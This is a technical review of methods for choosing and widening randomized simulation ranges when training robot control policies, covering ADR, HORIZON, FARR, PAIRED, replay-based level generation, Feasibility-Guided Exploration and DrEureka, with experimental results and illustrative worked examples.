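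On a real robot arm that had to push a gear onto a shaft, the policy trained with GoFlow succeeded in nine of ten trials. The policy trained on the full range succeeded in six, and those trained with ADR, DORAEMON and LSDR succeeded in five each. With only ten trials per method, the difference between nine and five could be due to chance. The full-range policy succeeded in six trials despite having zero coverage in simulation, so coverage of a huge range is a weak guide to success in the much narrower conditions of the real task.

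Curtis and colleagues also use the trained flow after deployment. The robot uses camera images to estimate the gear's position and how uncertain that estimate is. It starts the insertion only if most of the likely positions were sampled often enough by the flow in training and have a high enough predicted return for the agent. Otherwise it moves the camera closer and looks again.

### Committing, rolling back and refining

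When ADR widens a range too far, it can move the boundary back, but the policy keeps whatever it learned in the meantime. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, undo both. They trained a simulated four-legged robot with seven groups of parameters: motors, mass, disturbances, ground contact, inertia, center of mass and starting position. HORIZON widens one group at a time:

1. Save the policy and the current ranges as a checkpoint.
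2. Widen one group and continue training.
3. Check that episodes in the wider range last at least 85% of their maximum length and that the robot follows its speed commands closely enough.
4. Check the policy again under the checkpoint's conditions, where neither its tracking error nor its return may be more than 5% worse than before.
5. If both checks pass, commit the new range. If either fails, restore the checkpoint and choose another group or a smaller expansion.

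The smaller expansion goes 40% of the way from the last committed boundary to the one that failed. If the robot succeeds at twice its nominal mass but fails at three times, HORIZON next tries 2.4 times, then 2.16 if that fails too. When even the smallest step fails, HORIZON marks the boundary as the limit for now.

Step 4 guards against forgetting, since a robot can stay on its feet in the wider range while getting worse at what it could already do. In records of 1,509 attempted expansions, the group's committed range grew further over the next three decisions in 86% of cases where both checks had passed, compared with 56% where only the check in the wider range had passed.

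A group that fails can still be widened later. In one run, the motor group failed after about 4,500 training iterations, but HORIZON later committed a much wider motor range. Without rollback, the robot could not reliably stay upright after training on the hard ranges.

The most useful result for anyone writing a parameter list is that widening all seven groups was worse than widening four. Bai and colleagues tested the policies with all seven groups shifted beyond realistic values:

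| Training | Success, all seven groups shifted |
|---|---|
| HORIZON, four groups | 36.8% |
| HORIZON, all seven groups | 28.1% |
| One policy trained to imitate single-group specialists | 16.5% |

The four groups were motors, mass, disturbances and center of mass. The other three were already easy for the robot, and widening them took up training time. Bai and colleagues chose the four partly by testing pairs of groups on the same seven-group shift, which favors that choice. On combinations they hadn't used to choose the groups, the seven-group policy was slightly better in a few cases. They also report 14.7% for a baseline called ADR, but they cite Mehta and colleagues' Active Domain Randomization for it, so the figure isn't evidence against OpenAI's algorithm.

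Tests of HORIZON on a real Unitree Go2 involved tying 15 cm extensions to the legs, locking the knees and hanging iron balls of 3 or 5 kg from the body. The comparison policy, trained with ranges close to the nominal values, mostly failed. This result supports wide ranges over narrow ones, but the tests didn't compare HORIZON with other ways of widening them.

### One number for all the ranges

A simpler approach ties every range to a single difficulty setting. In *LUCID*, Gupta, Shi and Yuan (2026) trained a robot hand this way, using a number between 0 and 1 to control gravity, random forces on the object and the precision the task requires. At 0, gravity is almost absent and the tolerances are loose. At 1, gravity is at full strength and everything else is at its hardest. Each simulated robot has its own difficulty level, which rises when the robot completes its task and falls when it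 doesn't. The average of these levels sets the number for all the robots.

This method needs no boundary tests, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But the designer has to choose the final ranges by hand, and the program only sets how fast to approach them. If the robot can't cope with strong forces, gravity and the tolerances stop advancing too, and the designer can't tell from the number which parameter is responsible.

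Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, automate even less. They train a small self-driving car and start distorting its camera images only after its average return passes a threshold. The distortion then grows on a fixed schedule up to a preset maximum, even if the car starts to struggle.

### What the agent can handle and what the target contains

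All the methods that choose their own final ranges have the same weakness as widening by hand. They stop widening when the agent can no longer cope, regardless of conditions in the target environment. For the Rubik's cube, ADR widened the range of gravity to between 6 and 14 m/s², although gravity in the laboratory stayed at about 9.8 m/s². Handa and colleagues' robot hand practiced with blocks that had 1% of the normal friction.

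The error can also go the other way. If the delivery robot's range stops at a friction of 0.4 and a wet floor has 0.3, ADR leaves the wet floor out without any warning. It can't tell whether the task is impossible at 0.3 or the agent just needs more practice. (Regret-based curricula try to make this distinction by estimating how much better another policy could do.)

Akkaya and colleagues argue that wide ranges are useful even when much of what they cover is unrealistic. If the training environments are too varied for the network to memorize a solution for each, a policy with memory has to learn to identify its current environment. It may then adapt to a real robot that matches none of the simulations exactly.

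They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand flipped the cube 50 times. A flip eventually took about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds less than the first one. When they erased the policy's memory partway through, flips became slower again and then recovered, although the cube and the hand hadn't changed. They also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from the policy's memory. At the start of a run, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance, but after a few seconds they were correct more than 80% of the time. Its predictions of the cube's mass were correct only 50% to 60% of the time, perhaps because mass matters less for the task.

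The real hand also kept working, at least for several moves, when the team put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The simulator included none of these disturbances. The team didn't measure success rates in these tests.

There is good evidence that the policy adapts, but it is less clear how much of the improvement on the real hand comes from wider ranges. In the longer ADR runs, the ranges and the training time grew together. ADR and hand-set ranges had equal training time in only two comparisons, the 13.8-day policies on the block and the two-week policies on the cube. The ADR policy did better in both, but by only two moves on the cube. Wider ranges also don't guarantee good results. Handa and colleagues found that policies trained with the same ranges but different random seeds behaved quite differently on the real hand. In HORIZON,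 three extra groups made the combined test harder to pass.

A delivery robot cannot adapt to a wet floor before touching it. The designer has to check that the final range includes hazards like this, and the agent has to handle them on the first attempt.

### Choices that stay manual

The designer still has to list the parameters, since none of these methods adds missing ones. Every method also needs a definition of success, a limit on how fast the ranges may grow, and usually a limit on how far they may extend.

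| Method | What counts as coping | Pace | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectorised ADR | widen above 20 targets, narrow below 5 | one step size per parameter | optional; mass and size keep fixed ranges |
| DORAEMON | 50% of runs reach a set return | limit on KL divergence | set for every parameter |
| GoFlow | balance between return and entropy | weight on change | set for every parameter |
| HORIZON | episode length, tracking error, no forgetting | growth factor and the 40% rule | set for every group |
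| LUCID | task completed within tolerance | rise and fall of difficulty levels | the final ranges themselves |

The designer now controls the width of the ranges largely through the success threshold. Tiboni and colleagues trained a simulated hopper with required returns of 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800. Lower requirements led to wider distributions and lower typical returns. The threshold can be easier to choose than the width, because a designer who can't say how slippery the floors are may still be able to say how many failed deliveries are acceptable.

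Step sizes need tuning too. Handa and colleagues gave each parameter its own step size because this made training more stable, though it took more work. Tiboni and colleagues tuned DORAEMON's pace for each task because faster growth sometimes harmed the policy.

Outer limits keep the simulator from producing nonsense, such as negative friction or masses so small that the physics becomes unstable. They can also determine the result. If the agent copes everywhere, the final range is simply the one the designer typed in (or got from a language model). The record for an automatically widened range should therefore state why each boundary stopped, as in this invented entry:

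```
parameter        nominal   range         basis
floor friction   0.7       0.45 to 1.2   ADR, 200 episodes per test, widen at 90%

lower: stopped by the threshold

upper: stopped by the outer limit
```

An auditor can then see that more training might lower the 0.45, whereas the 1.2 will stay until someone changes the limit.

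## Letting an adversary search widely but barring impossible cases

A designer can start with ranges that are deliberately too wide instead of widening narrow ones. An adversary searches the full ranges, but a rule bars it from environments where no policy could succeed. Lanier and colleagues proposed one such method, FARR, in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* to address the problem that hand-set ranges don't scale.

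### A penalty for impossible environments

The designer chooses a return λ. An environment θ is λ-feasible if some policy gets an expected return of at least λ in it. Write best(θ) for the highest expected return that any policy can get in θ. FARR changes the payoff of the robust game to

```
payoff(π, θ)  =  J(π, θ)   if best(θ) ≥ λ
payoff(π, θ)  =  C         if best(θ) < λ
```

The agent maximizes this payoff and the adversary minimizes it. C is a constant larger than any return the agent can get. Whatever the agent's policy, the adversary therefore does worse by choosing an infeasible environment than any feasible one, so infeasible choices are strictly dominated. A strictly dominated choice never appears in a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. As long as at least one environment is feasible, every equilibrium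 of the FARR game is also an equilibrium of the ordinary robust game restricted to feasible environments. The designer doesn't need to know in advance which environments are feasible.

The agent can't influence C, so Lanier and colleagues train it on the ordinary reward and use the penalty only to score the adversary.

In their smallest example, an adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets: the left one, the harder-to-reach middle one, or the locked right one. The robot can't see where the bowl is and has to decide whether to try to fetch it. It is penalized if it tries and fails. The example uses λ = 1 and C = 500, and the other payoffs below are invented to fit the description.

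| | Left | Middle | Right, locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tries | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Robot doesn't try | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible return | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff under FARR, robot tries | 2 | 1 | 500 |
| Payoff under FARR, robot doesn't try | 0 | 0 | 500 |

In the original game, trying has a worst case of −1 and not trying has a worst case of 0, so the robot never tries. Under FARR, the adversary receives a penalty of 500 for choosing the locked cabinet. The adversary's best choice is now the middle cabinet, and the robot always tries. This is the right policy if people only put the bowl in unlocked cabinets.

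The choice of λ still matters. If λ were 0, the locked cabinet would count as feasible, because a robot that doesn't try gets 0. The robot would then go back to never trying.

### The training loop

To find an equilibrium, Lanier and colleagues use Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), a general method for two-player games that keeps a growing list of strategies for each side:

1. Start with a few policies and a few environments, and put the payoff of every pairing in a table.
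2. Solve the table as a small game. This gives a probability for each policy and each environment.
3. Train a new policy on environments drawn with those probabilities.
4. Pick three new environments at random and train a specialist in each. If a specialist's return is below λ, mark its environment as infeasible.
5. Add the new policy and environments to the table, and return to step 2.

The result is a mixture of policies, and the robot draws one from it at the start of each run. Solving the table takes about a second, so nearly all the time goes into training the new policy and the three specialists.

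### Why the agents jumped into the lava

In Lava World, the grid world described earlier, the adversary can hide the goal in any of the 24 cells other than the agent's starting cell. Suppose, for illustration, that five of those cells are safe and the agent can check them all in five steps. An agent that jumps into the lava at once gets −15 wherever the goal is. An agent that searches the safe cells first gets −2 on average if the goal is on one of them. If the goal is in the lava, it gets −20, whether it jumps in after the five steps or waits until the run ends.

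| Policy | Goal on a safe cell | Goal in the lava | Average over all 24 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at once | −15 | −15 | −15 |
| Search first | −2 | −20 | −16.25 |

An adversary looking for the lowest return puts the goal in the lava, where jumping scores 5 points more than searching. Domain randomization with uniform sampling also favors jumping, because 19 of the 24 goals are in the lava. With eight safe cells instead of five, searching would have the higher average return, so the result of domain randomization depends on how many impossible cases the designer includes.

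With λ = −10, FARR bars the lava goals because even a specialist can't score above −15 on them. A specialist for a safe goal walks straight to it and loses only a few points. Any λ between those two levels would bar the same goals, so the designer doesn't have to choose it precisely. The adversary then hides the goal among the safe cells, and the agent has to search them in an unpredictable order. FARR's agent had the highest worst-case return over the safe goals of the four methods tested.

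The training loop also mattered. When Lanier and colleagues instead trained the agent, the adversary and the specialist continuously against each other, the policies kept cycling and the worst-case return over the safe goals never rose above −9.

### Pushing three simulated robots

The other tests used the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D. At every step, the simulator pushed the robot's torso horizontally with a random force between −100 and 100. The adversary chose two numbers between 0 and 10, which set the shape of a beta distribution for the force. With both numbers at 10, the pushes average zero and typically have a size of around 20. With one at 10 and the other near 0, the robot faces an almost constant push of 100, which makes the task virtually impossible.

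Returns here vary smoothly with the force, so λ determines how much of the adversary's range is feasible. Lanier and colleagues tried λ values of −1,000, 0 and 1,000 for HalfCheetah, and 200, 400 and 600 for the other two environments. They scored each method by its lowest average return among the feasible settings on a grid.

FARR did well with every robot and every λ. Its adversary chose some settings well inside the feasible region and others right at the edge. The standard adversary always chose the hardest pushes, which were outside the feasible region, and its agents failed to learn. Domain randomization and training on regret both did well on Hopper at λ = 600, and training on regret also did well on HalfCheetah at λ = 1,000. Those are the highest thresholds tested, so only the easier pushes counted in the score. At lower thresholds, both methods usually left the agent vulnerable to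 some feasible setting.

Every randomly chosen setting needed its own specialist, trained for six or seven million steps. A typical experiment took about 72 hours, even though the adversary set only two numbers.

Random search gets much worse as the number of parameters grows. If the hard but feasible environments occupied half of each range, 150 random draws over ten parameters would have only a 14% chance of finding any of them. With FARR, the designer doesn't have to set the ranges exactly, but still has to search a large space. Lanier and colleagues leave a better search method to future work.

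If a specialist scores below λ only because its environment is hard to learn from scratch, FARR stops the adversary from choosing that environment, even though it is one of those the agent most needs to practice.

### One threshold in place of many ranges

FARR replaces a list of range limits with a single number, but that number can change the agent's behavior as much as a range limit would. In the earlier floor example, the bold policy earns a return of 100 if friction is at least 0.5, and the cautious policy earns 60 if friction is at least 0.3. The designer now lets the adversary search from 0.1 to 1.

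| λ | Feasible floors | Policy with the best worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | neither, both score 0 |
| above 0, up to 60 | friction of at least 0.3 | cautious |
| above 60, up to 100 | friction of at least 0.5 | bold |

If the designer sets λ = 80, the robot falls on a floor with friction 0.4, just as it would if the lower bound had been 0.5. At any λ up to 60, the robot guards against floors with friction 0.3 even if it will never meet one. FARR removes only impossible environments, so an environment that is possible but never occurs stays in the set and can still make the agent too cautious.

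Lanier and colleagues suggest setting λ to the lowest average return that an ideal agent would get in any environment it will meet after deployment. Sometimes λ follows from the reward, for instance when completing the task guarantees a minimum return. They tested only cases where λ was known. When λ is unknown, they say setting the adversary's limits by hand may be better if there are few parameters, but if there are many, they expect λ to be easier to tune than a long list of ranges and rules.

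A single λ also has to suit every environment in the set. If a delivery robot loses a point per step, its best return might be −8 on a short route and −40 on a long one. With λ = −10, FARR would bar the long route even though nothing blocks it. The designer would have to measure the return relative to the length of the route.

### Environments that are feasible only one at a time

FARR tests each environment with its own specialist, but the finished agent often can't tell which environment it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. The agent gets a return of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for choosing the wrong arm.

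A specialist can get a return of 1 in either maze, so both are feasible at λ = 1. A single agent that goes left with probability q has an average return of 2q − 1 in the first maze and 1 − 2q in the second. One of these is always zero or less, so no policy has a worst-case return above 0. The λ in FARR therefore determines which environments are admitted but does not guarantee the agent's return.

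This can also bring back passive behavior. If the wrong arm returned −3 instead, choosing an arm by coin toss would return −1 on average. An agent that could stay at the entrance for a return of 0 would do that, even though both mazes are feasible. To avoid this, the designer has to give the agent a way to find out which maze it is in, or test feasibility for groups of environments that look alike.

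### Regret avoids impossible cases without a threshold

Two years before FARR, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, had proposed another way to keep an adversary from choosing impossible environments. Their adversary maximizes the agent's regret:

```
regret(π, θ)  =  best(θ) − J(π, θ)
```

The agent minimizes its largest regret. If every policy fails equally badly in an environment, the regret there is zero, so the adversary has no reason to choose that environment. The designer doesn't need to set λ.

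One of their examples has two policies and two environments. Policy A returns 0 in both, and policy B returns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Worst-case training selects A, because A's worst return is 0 and B's is −1. But A has a regret of 100 in the first environment, while B's largest regret is 1, so minimizing the largest regret selects B.

Dennis and colleagues also proved that minimizing the largest regret gives a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, under three conditions. Every achievable return must be clearly a success or a failure. The returns within each class must differ by less than the gap between the classes. And a single policy must succeed in every environment where any policy can, which is not true of the two T-shaped mazes. When all three conditions hold, that policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while any policy that fails in a solvable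 environment has a regret at least as large as the gap.

Since best(θ) is unknown, the method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent called the antagonist. In each round, the adversary builds an environment and both agents try it several times. The estimated regret is the antagonist's highest return minus the main agent's average return. The adversary and the antagonist train to increase this number, and the main agent trains to reduce it. If the reward favors quick solutions, the adversary gains most from the easiest task that the antagonist can do and the main agent can't, so the tasks have to get harder as the main agent improves.

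They trained agents in mazes built by the adversary and tested them on mazes designed by people, with 50 trials on each.

| Training method | Solved "Labyrinth" | Solved "Maze" |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Standard adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 0% | 0% |

In another test, the adversary could twist the joints of a simulated hopper, and its strength limit rose from 10% to 100% of the agent's own strength. Once the standard adversary reached full strength, it kept the agent's return at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable, and its agent coped better with changed masses and friction. This is the clearest evidence that using regret can reduce the need to tune a force limit by hand.

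### The objection to regret

Lanier and colleagues object that an adversary maximizing regret looks for environments where better behavior would raise the return most, rather than the hardest feasible ones. They consider regret useful for training a broadly capable agent, but unsuitable when the designer wants the best worst-case return over a particular set of environments.

In the floor example, if the agent can choose at random between the two policies at the start of each run, it minimizes its largest regret by choosing the bold one 40% of the time.

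| Friction | Best possible return | Regret, bold | Regret, cautious | Regret, bold 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 100 | 0 | 40 | 24 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 24 |
| below 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The impossible floors are excluded without a threshold, as intended. But on a floor with friction 0.4, the mixture slips in 40% of runs and returns 36 on average, whereas FARR with λ = 60 would choose the cautious policy, which returns 60. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because an average return of 36 is neither a clear success nor a clear failure. A designer who cares about falls should prefer FARR here, while one who cares about lost performance might accept the mixture.

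Regret also doesn't exclude every environment that λ would. When the goal is in lava, the best possible return is −15 and an agent that searches first gets −20, so its regret is 5. In the Lava World experiment, the regret adversary put most goals on safe cells but some in the lava, and the agent trained against it had a lower worst-case return over the safe goals than FARR's agent.

### Regret in practice

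PAIRED's guarantee applies only if training reaches an equilibrium, and later work found several ways training can go wrong. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes racing experiments in which the adversary found tracks early on that the main agent couldn't handle, and the agent never recovered. The adversary then had no incentive to build harder tracks. After five million steps, the main agent still couldn't drive around simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily.

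The adversary's task is also hard. In the maze environment, it has to set more than 169 parameters before it gets any reward, and its designs tended to collapse into a narrow range. Mediratta and colleagues added a bonus for variety, in some versions replaced the learned adversary with an evolutionary search, and had the main agent imitate the antagonist. With these changes, PAIRED matched or beat the best competing methods of the time.

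Even a perfectly trained regret adversary can leave an agent only partly trained. Beukman and colleagues add ordinary mazes to the two T-shaped ones, with a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal. The agent's regret can't fall below 1 on the T-shaped mazes and is at most 0.9 on an ordinary maze. So the adversary keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues propose to hold the agent's behavior fixed in the situations it already handles as well as it can, then minimize the largest regret over the remaining environments, and repeat.

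Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that PAIRED isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and probably won't with neural networks on both sides. In their alternative, the adversary adjusts the probabilities of a fixed list of environments and gets a bonus for spreading probability across them. They proved that this version converges to a point where neither side can gain much from small changes. It beat earlier methods in two of three test environments, though the tested version departed from some of the proof's assumptions because that worked better. The method still needs best(θ) when regret is the score.

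### Feasibility-Guided Exploration

*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feasibility-Guided Exploration (FGE), which bars impossible cases without training a specialist for each environment. FGE applies to tasks where the agent only has to stay safe, for example by not crashing. It looks for the largest set of parameter values for which one policy can keep the agent safe.

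If the simulator has no randomness, one safe run proves that a parameter value is feasible, but a crash doesn't prove that the value is infeasible, because a better policy might have stayed safe. FGE therefore keeps a list of every value at which any policy so far has stayed safe.

A neural network, the classifier, learns from this list to predict which values are feasible. A share α of its training examples come from the list and always carry the label "feasible". The rest come from the latest runs and carry whatever label the run produced. For a value θ on the list, the classifier's ideal output is

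```
( α × d(θ)  +  (1 − α) × r(θ) × p(θ) )  /  ( α × d(θ)  +  (1 − α) × r(θ) )
```

Here d(θ) is how often θ comes up in the list, r(θ) is how often it comes up in the latest runs, and p(θ) is the current policy's chance of staying safe at θ. Suppose α is 0.5 and θ comes up equally often in both. Even if the current policy crashes every time with θ, the ideal classifier's output is still 0.5, which is enough to count as feasible with the threshold used in the experiments. An impossible value never gets the label "feasible", so the ideal classifier outputs 0 for it, though a real network can make mistakes.

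FGE then draws training environments from three sources:

- 88% are values that the classifier doesn't yet consider feasible, so that the agent can discover new ones.
- 10% are feasible values where the policy recently did badly. This is the adversary's part, and it is limited to values the classifier accepts.
- 2% come from the designer's original distribution.

Most training is therefore on unsolved values, some of them impossible. FARR's adversary avoids impossible values, but FGE has to try unsolved ones to find out which the policy can solve. The policy receives the parameter values as an input, so in principle it can learn to give up on impassable roads without giving up on passable ones.

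In one test environment, 90% of the starting positions are easy, 9.99% are impossible and 0.01% are hard but feasible, so uniform sampling would give the agent a hard but feasible start once in 10,000 draws on average. In another environment, a simulated hopper has to recover from a start above a gap between two platforms. By the middle of training, FGE was drawing a third of its samples from that gap, and it eventually solved the gap starts.

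On hard cases, FGE achieved over 50% more coverage than the best of eight earlier methods, which included PAIRED, FARR and domain randomization. Hard cases are parameter values that at least one method made safe but domain randomization never did. This measure favors FGE somewhat, because a value that only FGE made safe counts as a failure for every other method. It also leaves out feasible values that no method made safe. Removing FGE's search for new feasible values reduced coverage considerably, and removing its practice on known weak spots made training unstable.

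Most of the tasks had only one or two varying parameters. The largest had nine, which set the positions of a lunar lander, its landing platform and two obstacles, the lander's angle, and the platform's width. FGE again had the highest safety rate, this time against three earlier methods. Searching nine parameters is harder than searching FARR's two, but still much easier than searching the layouts of a warehouse with a hundred shelves.

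The method's assumptions exclude many real tasks. In a simulator with random pushes, a policy may stay safe by luck. If no policy can stay safe in more than 10% of runs, 20 attempts can still have an 88% chance of producing at least one safe run, and FGE would then add the environment to its list permanently. The method doesn't yet handle random dynamics, which So and colleagues leave to future work. A delivery robot's policy also can't take the friction of the next floor as an input, because that value is unknown, and floors that are feasible one at a time may again not be feasible together.

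### Limiting the damage at each state

FARR and FGE accept or reject whole environments. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues instead adjust the adversary's strength during a run, so that it can push hard on open ground and only gently on a narrow bridge. For each state and action, the attack has to satisfy

```
best return under the attack  ≥  worst + α × (nominal − worst)
```

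The nominal value is the best return achievable from that point without an attack, and the worst value is the best return achievable under the strongest attack allowed. If these are 100 and 20, an attack with α = 0.6 has to leave a return of at least 68 within reach. At α = 0 the adversary can do anything within its limits, and at α = 1 it can't do any lasting damage. (This α is unrelated to the one in FGE.)

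The exact values are unknown in large problems, so a neural network predicts the return for each state and attack size, based on a slowly updated copy of the agent's policy. The program tries 40 sizes, each 25% smaller than the last, and finds the largest that satisfies the condition. It then draws the actual size at random, with a 1% chance of exceeding that limit. The occasional stronger attacks give the network data on what happens beyond the limit.

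In the small grid world where standard robust planning kept the agent away from the goal, planning with α = 0.3 let the agent reach it. Schott and colleagues then tested the neural-network version on HalfCheetah, with an adversary that corrupted the agent's observations. They trained an agent normally for 20 million steps and then against the adversary for another 30 million.

Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 was best. Agents trained with a fixed attack size did well mainly at that size, while those trained with random sizes were robust over a wider range. The agent trained with α = 0.6 beat the random-size agents at every attack size tested and when there was no attack. With other kinds of observation attack, agents trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better than the α = 0.6 agent at that size.

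These results come from one robot and three random seeds. Schott and colleagues haven't yet tested attacks on the dynamics in the neural-network version, so it is unknown whether the method would help with friction, mass or pushes. The designer also still sets a maximum attack size. In the experiments, the best limits were 0.3 for calculating the worst case and 0.5 for the occasional stronger attacks, and finding them took a grid search.

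## Generating layouts and events, and asking language models for ranges

FARR and PAIRED discourage an adversary from choosing impossible environments, but the designer still has to give the adversary a way to describe an environment. One number is enough to describe friction. For floor plans and series of events, the designer writes or trains a generator, a program that turns some input into a complete environment. The uncertainty set is then every environment the generator can produce.

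### Ways to describe a layout

The table applies four common descriptions to the delivery robot's warehouse. The examples are invented.

| Description | Input to the generator | Example of what it can't produce |
|---|---|---|
| List of cells | shelf, pallet or open floor for each cell | a wet patch, if "wet" isn't a cell type |
| Sequence of edits | which cell to change next, from a starting plan | plans that need more edits than the limit |
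| Procedural settings | number of aisles, aisle width, share of aisles blocked | diagonal aisles, if the program draws only straight ones |
| Point in a latent space | a short list of numbers that a neural network decodes | plans very unlike the network's training examples |

Events can take the same forms. A shift might be a list of events, each with a starting time and a duration.

A list of cells is the most flexible way to describe a layout, but also the hardest to search. If each cell is either open or blocked, a 13-by-13 grid has about 7 × 10^50 layouts and a 21-by-21 grid has about 6 × 10^132. The settings of a procedural generator are much easier to search, but most of the bounds are then implicit in the program that generates the layout.

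A neural network can learn to compress sample layouts into short lists of numbers, which are points in a latent space, and to rebuild the layouts from them. An adversary can then search over a few numbers instead of 169 cells. CLUTR, which Azad, Gur and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines this with PAIRED's way of estimating regret. The adversary picks a point, and the network decodes it into a layout. The designer now limits the possible layouts largely by choosing the samples, rather than by setting ranges.

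### Replaying and mutating useful levels

Researchers call one generated environment a level. The simplest way to find useful levels is to draw many at random and keep the good ones. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced in 2021, does this in a loop:

1. Draw a random level and run the agent in it.
2. Score the level with an estimate of the agent's regret.
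3. Keep the highest-scoring levels in a list.
4. Alternate between training on levels from the list and drawing new ones.

ACCEL (2022) adds mutation, which makes small random edits to levels on the list, such as moving one wall, and keeps the edited levels that score well. A hard maze can therefore develop from an easy one in small steps.

Without PAIRED's antagonist, these methods need another way to score levels. One common score compares the highest return the agent has achieved in a level with the return it expects there. This estimate of regret is low if the agent has never done well in the level. Another score, learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. It is 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10%, and zero if the agent always fails, whether the level is impossible or the agent has yet to learn it.

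PLR depends on random draws to find the levels it keeps, and ACCEL also depends on random edits. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when useful levels are rare. Its mazes contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes, the agent can ignore both and walk around the door to the goal. Only a small share of mazes require the key, and these are probably the hardest to learn.

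### A learned generator for larger mazes

A learned generator could learn to produce mazes that require the key. But when a generator builds the whole maze first, as PAIRED's adversary does, the reward doesn't show which of its many choices led to it. Mead and colleagues' method, DEGen, builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in at each step only the cells that have just come into view. The generator's reward for those cells comes from the part of the regret estimate that covers the agent's next steps.

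The regret estimate is also new. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.4 at the start, reaches a place where it expects 0.9, and then moves to one where it expects 0.1. If the predictions are right and we ignore discounting, a better policy could have achieved 0.9, so the agent lost at least 0.8. The score averages such losses over the run. Because the agent may overestimate its chances in an impossible maze, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This also discards solvable mazes that are still too hard for the agent.

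They trained agents eight times with each method and tested them on human-designed mazes. On ordinary 13-by-13 mazes, DEGen started more slowly than the replay methods but ended about level with the best of them. A generator that built the whole maze first did much worse than every other method. On 13-by-13 mazes with keys, DEGen did best, and its lead grew when the training mazes were 17 or 21 cells wide. The new score also improved PLR and ACCEL.

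DEGen takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, but the comparison matched the methods on agent updates, not computing time. Giving the replay methods four times as much training might have narrowed the gap. DEGen also requires information about which parts of the level the agent can see at each moment. This is easy to get in a grid, but Mead and colleagues expect it to be harder in three-dimensional games and real robotics.

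### What the convergence guarantee covers

Mead and colleagues don't prove that their training converges. Monette and colleagues prove convergence only for a fixed list of levels. Their proof requires every level to keep some minimum probability and the agent to keep trying every action occasionally. It also gives an upper bound on the number of training steps. For long lists, this bound grows at least with the cube of the number of levels, so doubling the list multiplies it by about eight or more. Training may take far fewer steps in practice.

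The tested version usually replaced low-scoring levels with new random ones, which the proof doesn't allow. On XLand-Minigrid, a set of grid-world tasks, it clearly beat earlier methods only when it scored levels by learnability, which the proof doesn't cover either. The results came closest to the theory on ordinary mazes, where the program could calculate exact regret. On the hardest solvable mazes, scoring by regret gave much better results than any other method.

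In Craftax, a survival game, a fixed list of levels worked better than a changing one. The game's training and test levels came from the same distribution, so the initial list probably contained many useful levels. A warehouse designer can't assume the same about an initial list of layouts, and a convergence guarantee doesn't cover layouts missing from the list.

### Several continuous parameters at once

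Some layouts need only a few continuous settings, such as how sharply a road turns and how often obstacles appear. *Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (Ray, 2026) widens the ranges of such settings together. The agent's value network predicts its return in 200 sampled environments. The program then calculates how raising each upper bound would change the average prediction, and raises the bounds that would lower it. Lower bounds stay at the easy end, so the designer has to know which end of each range is easy.

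Ray tested this on a racing car with two parameters and a two-legged walker with three, using five training runs per method. One version of the method adds a penalty for sudden shifts in the training distribution.

| Training | Car, average reward | Car, collisions | Walker, average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest setting only | 540 | 1.85 | 90 |
| Full ranges from the start | 557 | 1.18 | 111 |
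| Upper bounds raised on a fixed schedule | 617 | 0.39 | 117 |
| Ray's method, no penalty | 448 | 0.58 | 127 |
| Ray's method, with penalty | 650 | 0.60 | 112 |

A different version of Ray's method got the highest reward on each task. Neither version beat the fixed schedule on both tasks, and the fixed schedule led to fewer collisions. The standard deviations, between 122 and 178, are also large compared with most of the differences. The outer limits were fixed in advance (0.05 to 0.13 for obstacle probability, for example), and the tests used the same limits.

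### DrEureka

Outer limits like these depend on knowing something about roads, floors and motors, which a language model may have picked up from its training text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had GPT-4 choose the ranges for a Unitree Go1 robot that had to run forward at 2 m/s. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes several reward functions as code, with instructions to favor safe and smooth movement. The program trains a policy with each one and reports the results, and GPT-4 writes improved versions.
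2. The program takes the best policy, trained without randomization, and varies one physics parameter at a time over a wide preset range. It records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still meets a success criterion.
3. GPT-4 receives the task description, the parameter names and these limits. It chooses which parameters to randomize and a range for each, and gives its reasons. The program asks for 16 independent proposals.
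4. The program trains a policy on each proposal, and the team tests all of them on the real robot.

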